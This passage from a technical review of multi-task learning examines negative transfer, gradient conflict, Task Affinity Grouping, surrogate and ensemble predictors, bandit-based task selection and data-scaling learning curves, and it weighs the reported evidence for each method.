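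Their results for mixed training test transfer more directly. With reinforcement learning, the joint model scored lower than the single-domain models on all four domains. Most of the drops were about 2 points or less, but science fell from 48.5% to 43.2%. Negative transfer therefore occurred even though the parameter changes were nearly perpendicular. Zhu and colleagues mention unequal gradient sizes as a possible cause.

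Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found another way that training on one task can damage another without overall gradient conflict. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Mathematics accuracy fell from 66.5% to 59.9% after question answering and to 57.7% after creative writing. In joint training, the cosine between the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero, but individual parts of the network showed consistent conflict or agreement. For example, inner products of −4 in one part and +4 in another sum to zero, even though the update harms mathematics in the first part and helps it in the second.

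They write the change in the mathematics loss after later training has moved the parameters by $\delta$ as

$$\Delta L=g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\bar H\,\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the end of mathematics training and $\bar H$ is the curvature, averaged along the path. If mathematics training has converged, $g$ is small and comparing gradients reveals little. Damage can then come mostly from the second term, which is large if later training moves the parameters in a direction where the mathematics loss curves steeply. In the direction that Ding and colleagues selected, the curvature was four to seven times that in comparable random directions.

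Undoing selected changes, with a budget of 9.8%, supports this explanation because it recovered 57.4% of the accuracy that mathematics had lost during training on question answering, while question answering changed little. The shape of the loss surface may therefore matter in the directions that another task pushes the model. Mueller and colleagues' sharpness measure instead uses the worst direction, and another task may never push the model that way. However, the repair experiment concerns training in sequence, so finding out whether these directions also explain transfer in joint training would require measuring them there.

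*One Step, One Lead* (2026) makes the related objection that most methods compare task gradients at the same parameter values, so they don't directly model interference between one update and the next.

*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* provides the best recent evidence that acting on gradient conflict helps. It applies MGDA, PCGrad or CAGrad separately to small blocks of parameters, and tests this by fine-tuning four language models on the same 1,630 examples in eight languages. All twelve combinations of model and method beat ordinary fine-tuning with equal amounts of each language, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. They also beat it by 0.9 to 2.7 points on five languages absent from the fine-tuning data.

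The size of the gains doesn't match the amount of conflict. Gradients from different languages often conflicted sharply in Llama-3-8B, while in Qwen3-8B they mostly agreed. Yet the gains on the eight training languages were 0.9 to 1.6 points for Llama and 1.1 to 1.4 for Qwen. If resolving conflict were the main benefit, Llama should have gained clearly more. The methods may also help by disrupting the pretrained model less, since ordinary fine-tuning left both Qwen models slightly worse on average than before. Testing a random change to the gradients, like the one Kurin and colleagues used to test GradDrop, would help separate these explanations.

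## Predicting which tasks will help from trial runs and data size

Gradient conflict predicts transfer poorly, so the surest way to find out which tasks help each other is to train them together and test the result. Trying every combination is rarely possible because $K$ tasks have $2^K-1$ non-empty subsets, or 255 for eight GLUE tasks, 1,048,575 for the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks and about 1.1 trillion for the 40 CelebA attributes. In *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021) needed about 83 minutes on one GPU to train a CelebA network on nine attributes. At that speed, training on all 511 subsets of the nine would take a month, and training on all subsets of 20 tasks would take 165 years.

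To train fewer networks, Standley and colleagues trained only the single tasks and the pairs, then estimated a task's loss in a larger group by averaging its losses in the pairs. This requires 45 networks for nine tasks and 210 for twenty. On their five tasks, the resulting groups performed about as well as those chosen after training every candidate group. But averaging ignores interactions among three or more tasks, which can also make pairwise and leave-one-out comparisons disagree.

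### Task Affinity Grouping

Fifty and colleagues' method, Task Affinity Grouping (TAG), needs only one training run to choose the groups. They train all the tasks in one network and pause at regular intervals. During a pause, they update the shared encoder on task $i$ alone, recompute the loss of task $j$ on the same batch, and then restore the encoder. The affinity of task $i$ onto task $j$ is

$$Z_{i\to j}=1-\frac{L_j(\theta-\eta\nabla L_i,\ \phi_j)}{L_j(\theta,\ \phi_j)},$$

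where $\theta$ stands for the encoder's parameters and $\phi_j$ for those of task $j$'s head, which stays fixed.

Suppose the eyeglasses loss is 0.500. If an update on one attribute lowers the loss to 0.490, that attribute's affinity onto eyeglasses is 0.02. If an update on another attribute raises the loss to 0.505, the affinity is −0.01. TAG averages these values over the whole run. For larger groups, it also averages over the other tasks in the group, so a group containing both attributes would have an affinity of 0.005 onto eyeglasses. A search then picks the groups with the highest total affinity. A task can train in several networks, but only one of them supplies its final predictions.

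Each figure in the table is the sum of the error rates on the nine CelebA attributes, in percentage points. One network trained on all nine attributes had a total error of 50.00, and nine separate networks had a total of 49.99.

| Number of networks | TAG | Averaged pairs | Gradient cosine | Best of all groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.66 | 49.73 | 49.86 | 49.37 |
| 3 | 49.52 | 49.73 | 50.63 | 48.92 |
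| 4 | 49.49 | 49.73 | 49.51 | 48.57 |

With four networks, TAG lowered the total error by 0.51 points, or about 0.06 points per attribute. Four networks have four times as many parameters as one, but the extra capacity probably doesn't explain the gain, since a single network with four times as many channels per layer had a higher error, 50.57. TAG found its groups 22 times as fast as the averaged-pairs method.

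The last column is somewhat optimistic because Fifty and colleagues chose those groupings by their test error. When *Towards Principled Task Grouping for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) retested the pair of groups reported as best, a different grouping did better. TAG's own advantage is also fragile. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2026) reran TAG on the same nine attributes and got totals of 49.67 with two networks, 50.22 with three and 49.94 with four, compared with 50.02 for one joint network.

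Fifty and colleagues also used TAG to choose a single partner for each of the nine attributes. It chose the best partner for two and a better-than-random partner for seven. For one attribute it chose the worst partner, because all the affinities onto that attribute were nearly equal. They report a correlation of 0.93 between the results with TAG's partners and those with the best partners, but it falls to 0.63 without one attribute that had an unusually helpful partner.

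More direct tests are less favourable. Ayman and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between TAG's affinities and the measured gains for pairs of CelebA attributes. *It's a Match!* (Azorin, Gallo and colleagues, 2023) compared six affinity scores, including TAG's, on Taskonomy and found that they did not correlate well with the gains from joint training. The domain may matter, since *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between gradient similarity and the benefit of joint training on 66 pairs of chemical toxicity tasks.

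### Why faster learning may not mean better generalisation

For a small step, TAG's affinity is approximately

$$Z_{i\to j}\approx\frac{\eta\,\nabla L_i\cdot\nabla L_j}{L_j}.$$

With a step size of 0.01, a loss of 0.5 and an inner product of 1, this gives 0.02, as in the eyeglasses example. Affinity is therefore roughly a measure of gradient conflict that also accounts for the gradients' lengths. It estimates how much training on one task speeds up the fall in another's loss, not how well the network will do on new data once that loss is low.

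Suppose auxiliary task A makes the target's training loss fall twice as fast but leaves its test accuracy at any given loss unchanged, while task B has no effect on speed but raises test accuracy by 3 points at every loss. TAG would rank A higher. But if every network trains until the target's training loss reaches 0.01, A has no effect on test accuracy and B raises it by 3 points. Mueller and colleagues found large differences at equal training loss, so TAG could plausibly make this mistake in practice.

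Fifty and colleagues measured affinity on validation images instead of training images. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98, and the task groups chosen from them had almost identical errors. But each score still covers the effect of only one update, so it could miss a task that gradually changes which features the encoder learns while barely affecting another task's loss at any single step.

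In their Taskonomy results, TAG missed a large benefit. It grouped keypoint detection with edge detection, which gave a keypoint test loss of 0.0933, slightly worse than the 0.0910 from training on keypoints alone. Training keypoints with surface normals gave 0.0568. The averaged-pairs method found this pairing because it used results from fully trained networks. With three networks, its total test loss over the five tasks was 0.4923, compared with 0.5246 for TAG, but choosing its groups took 2,008 more processor-hours. Each network had only one run. As with Standley and colleagues' similar result, surface normals may mainly have helped the optimiser.

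Affinity can give the wrong ranking for the next joint update. Fifty and colleagues construct a simple example in which the target's loss starts at 7. An update on task B lowers it to 6.96 and an update on task C lowers it to 6.98, so B has the higher affinity. Adding the target's own gradient to each update lowers the loss to 6.09 with B and 6.07 with C. They prove that the affinity ranking is correct for a single step on a bowl-shaped loss if the gradients have equal lengths and C's gradient isn't too closely aligned with the target's.

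The best task groupings also depend on the training settings. When Fifty and colleagues doubled the learning rate or halved the batch size, different groupings had the lowest test error. Some of these changes may be due to chance, and repeating the search with the same settings but new seeds would show how many.

### Surrogate models

Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, predict final performance directly. For one target task, they draw random sets of auxiliary tasks, all of the same size, and train a joint network on each set plus the target. They record the target's loss on held-out data, then fit a simple model that predicts this loss by adding up one score per auxiliary task:

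$$\hat f(S)=\sum_{i\in S}s_i.$$

In an invented example with four auxiliary tasks, training the target task with pairs of them gives a held-out loss of 0.30 with A and B, 0.40 with A and C, 0.50 with B and C, and 0.35 with A and D. Scores of 0.10 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.25 for D add up to these losses, so the model predicts a loss of 0.45 for B and D, an untrained pair. If the target task reaches 0.42 alone, the model predicts negative transfer from that pair. In practice the results are noisy, so Li and colleagues train on many more sets than there are tasks and choose the scores with the smallest squared error.

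They found that eight sets per auxiliary task were enough. For one CIFAR-100 target with 19 possible auxiliary tasks, this would mean training about 152 networks instead of 524,288, one for every combination of tasks. Predicted and actual losses had an average rank correlation of 0.8 over 16 targets. The model distinguished positive from negative transfer with an F1 of about 0.8, calculated for whichever outcome was rarer. The method took up to 145 processor-hours. On two text datasets, training on less data for fewer epochs cut the time from 38 to 3 hours on one and from 31 to 4 hours on the other, and performance fell by less than half a point.

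The benchmarks included 25 language datasets, some from GLUE, and income prediction for 50 US states and Puerto Rico or the capital district, with each area as a separate task. On five language targets, networks trained with the selected auxiliary tasks beat single-task networks by 5.5% on average and networks trained on all the tasks by 5.4%. On CoLA, training on all the tasks did worse than single-task training. The method usually kept only three or four auxiliary tasks for a language target.

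Because the model is a sum, it can't account for overlap between tasks. If the encoder learns the same feature from tasks A and B, training on either one may lower the target's loss by 0.05, and training on both may still lower it by only 0.05, but the model would predict 0.10. Adding a term for every pair of tasks would solve this, but the number of networks needed would then grow with the square of the number of tasks.

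### The ensemble predictor

Ayman and colleagues combine the two approaches. They train all the tasks together once and calculate affinities from gradients that training already produces, so they don't need TAG's extra updates. They then train five or ten groups of tasks and measure how much each task's test loss improves over single-task training. They fit a smooth curve to predict improvement from affinity, then add a linear correction for which tasks are in the group. For example, if the curve predicts a 3% gain but groups containing a certain attribute usually do 1 point worse than predicted, the correction lowers the prediction to 2%.

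On CelebA, the predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the measured gains after five trial groups and 0.45 after ten, compared with 0.10 for TAG. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gains. With ten groups, the correction for individual tasks raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.45. The curve did no better than a straight line, so it doesn't explain most of the improvement over TAG.

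Better prediction led to slightly better groups. The total CelebA error was 49.92, 49.61 and 49.41 for two, three and four networks, so TAG still had a lower error with two. Ayman and colleagues define the gains by test loss, so if they used the same images to choose the groups and to score them, these totals are a little optimistic. The method calculates affinities faster than TAG, but the paper is inconsistent about how much faster. The text gives 46% less time on CelebA, while the appendix gives a drop from 6.88 to 2.51 hours, which is 64%.

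In a comparison using 32 trained CelebA groups, the ensemble predictor had a correlation of 0.57 with the measured gains and the surrogate model had 0.49. The surrogate's correlation was much higher in Li and colleagues' own tests, at 0.8, so correlations from different datasets are weak evidence of which method is better.

### Auxiliary tasks as a bandit problem

In a bandit problem, a player must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines to find the one with the highest average payout. Each play gives a noisy result. In BandiK, Millinghoffer and colleagues treat each set of auxiliary tasks as a machine. One play means training a network on a random 80% of the data and testing it on the rest.

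With 22 drug tasks, each target has 2,097,152 possible sets, so they reduce the choice before playing:

1. They measure transfer with the single-task, pairwise, leave-one-out and full-set comparisons, repeated on 500 divisions of the data.
2. They draw a graph with an arrow from each task to those it helps or hurts, then search it for promising sets. One search takes only the direct helpers of a target. Another also takes the helpers of those helpers, and a third looks for sets in which every task helps every other. Altogether the searches produce 398 sets.
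3. They play the bandit game, giving more plays to sets whose scores are variable or close to the best.

Each trained network gives a score for every task it contains, so a play for one target also provides evidence about others. The 150,000 plays produced about 1.4 million scores. For 18 of the 22 targets, the best set was one the graph search had built for a different target. Two tasks that seemed unrelated to all the others used 36% of the plays, probably because their sets scored almost equally and were hard to rank.

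Millinghoffer and colleagues report improvements on every task. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate such gains, although the large number of plays limits the problem. The method trains 288,000 networks, 138,000 of them in the first stage. This is feasible with small networks for drug data, but if each network took 83 minutes to train, the full procedure would take about 45 years on one processor.

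| Method | Networks trained | Signal | Benchmarks | Accuracy of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG | one, with extra updates | training loss after one update | CelebA, Taskonomy | correlation 0.16 on CelebA pairs |
| Surrogate model | up to eight per auxiliary task, for each target | held-out loss after training | language, census and weakly labelled text | rank correlation 0.8 |
| Ensemble predictor | one joint, one per task, and 5–10 groups | training gradients, then test loss | CelebA, electricity, chemistry, bus ridership | correlation 0.41–0.45 on CelebA groups |
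| BandiK | about 288,000 | held-out AUC and a related measure | 22 drug tasks | measures each candidate set directly |

### When trial runs differ from the final run

Choosing which tasks to train together by held-out performance in a trial can fail if the trial differs from the final training run. Wu (2026), in *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping*, tested this with a 2-billion-parameter language model and seven subjects, five branches of mathematics and two kinds of programming, that had to share four LoRA modules. Wu trained a new module for each subject, tested it on 80 problems from every subject, and used the results to choose which subjects should share a module.

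The predictor estimated that this grouping would score 2.0 points higher than one based on subject labels, which keeps the two branches of calculus together and the two branches of algebra together. In the final run, this grouping scored 2.4 points lower than the label-based one. It scored only 0.1 points higher than spreading every subject evenly over the modules, which is well within the margin of error.

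Wu can't isolate one cause of the shortfall. The trials started from new modules and used one subject each, while the final run started from partly trained modules and mixed several subjects. The trial results were also noisy. After correcting for 49 comparisons, no effect of one subject on another was significant in both repeats. Each grouping had only one final training run, so the size of the shortfall is also uncertain.

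### Learning curves over the amount of data

The methods above all keep the amount of data fixed or treat it as a way to save time. *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* instead varies the number of examples and trains a new network at each size. It fits the target's test performance with

$$P(n)=c-e^{\,b-an},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The parameter $c$ is the limit that performance approaches with unlimited data, and $a$ sets how quickly additional examples close the gap to it. The parameter $b$ sets the size of the gap at the start, which is $e^b$ with no examples.

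To measure the effect of auxiliary task $j$ on target $i$, the paper extends the curve to

$$P=c_{ij}-\exp\!\big(b-a_in_i-a_{ij}n_j-a_{i\Sigma}n_\Sigma\big),$$

where $n_j$ is the number of examples for the auxiliary task and $n_\Sigma$ the number for the other tasks together. The ratio $a_{ij}/a_i$ gives the value of an auxiliary example in target examples. If $a_i=0.001$ and $a_{ij}=0.0001$, then 5,000 auxiliary examples speed up learning as much as 500 target examples would. The *ATLAS* study of languages uses a similar conversion into data.

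An auxiliary task can reduce the amount of data a target task needs and still lower the target's performance limit. Suppose a target task trained alone starts at 0.50 and approaches a limit of 0.90 as its data grows. Suppose also that adding 5,000 auxiliary examples improves its performance when target data is scarce but lowers the limit to 0.88.

| Target examples | Alone | With the auxiliary task | Transfer |
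|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.753 | 0.791 | +0.038 |
| 3,000 | 0.880 | 0.868 | −0.012 |

Transfer changes from positive to negative at about 2,060 target examples, much as it does in the two-task regression. A trial at only one dataset size would not show this change.

The evidence for these curves comes from drug-target data with 244 proteins as tasks and about 50,000 chemical compounds, where about 90% of the labels are missing. The paper first fits $a_i$ to single-task results, then fits the combined effect of the other tasks to joint-training results. To estimate the effect of one auxiliary task, it adds another block of that task's data, retrains the network and records how results on the other tasks change. This works like TAG, with extra data in place of an extra update, but takes far more computation.

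Joint training improved AUC on 137 of the 244 tasks at an uncorrected significance level, far more than chance would produce. The improvement had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the change in $c$ and almost none with the change in $a$. In this data, joint training therefore seemed to help more by raising the limit on performance than by making each example more useful. Part of the correlation with the change in $c$ is unavoidable, because the fit estimates $c$ from the same test scores that define the improvement.

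The paper also ran TAG on the same 244 tasks. TAG's scores had rank correlations of at most 0.26 with the curve parameters, and training on its groups did not reliably beat training on all the tasks together.
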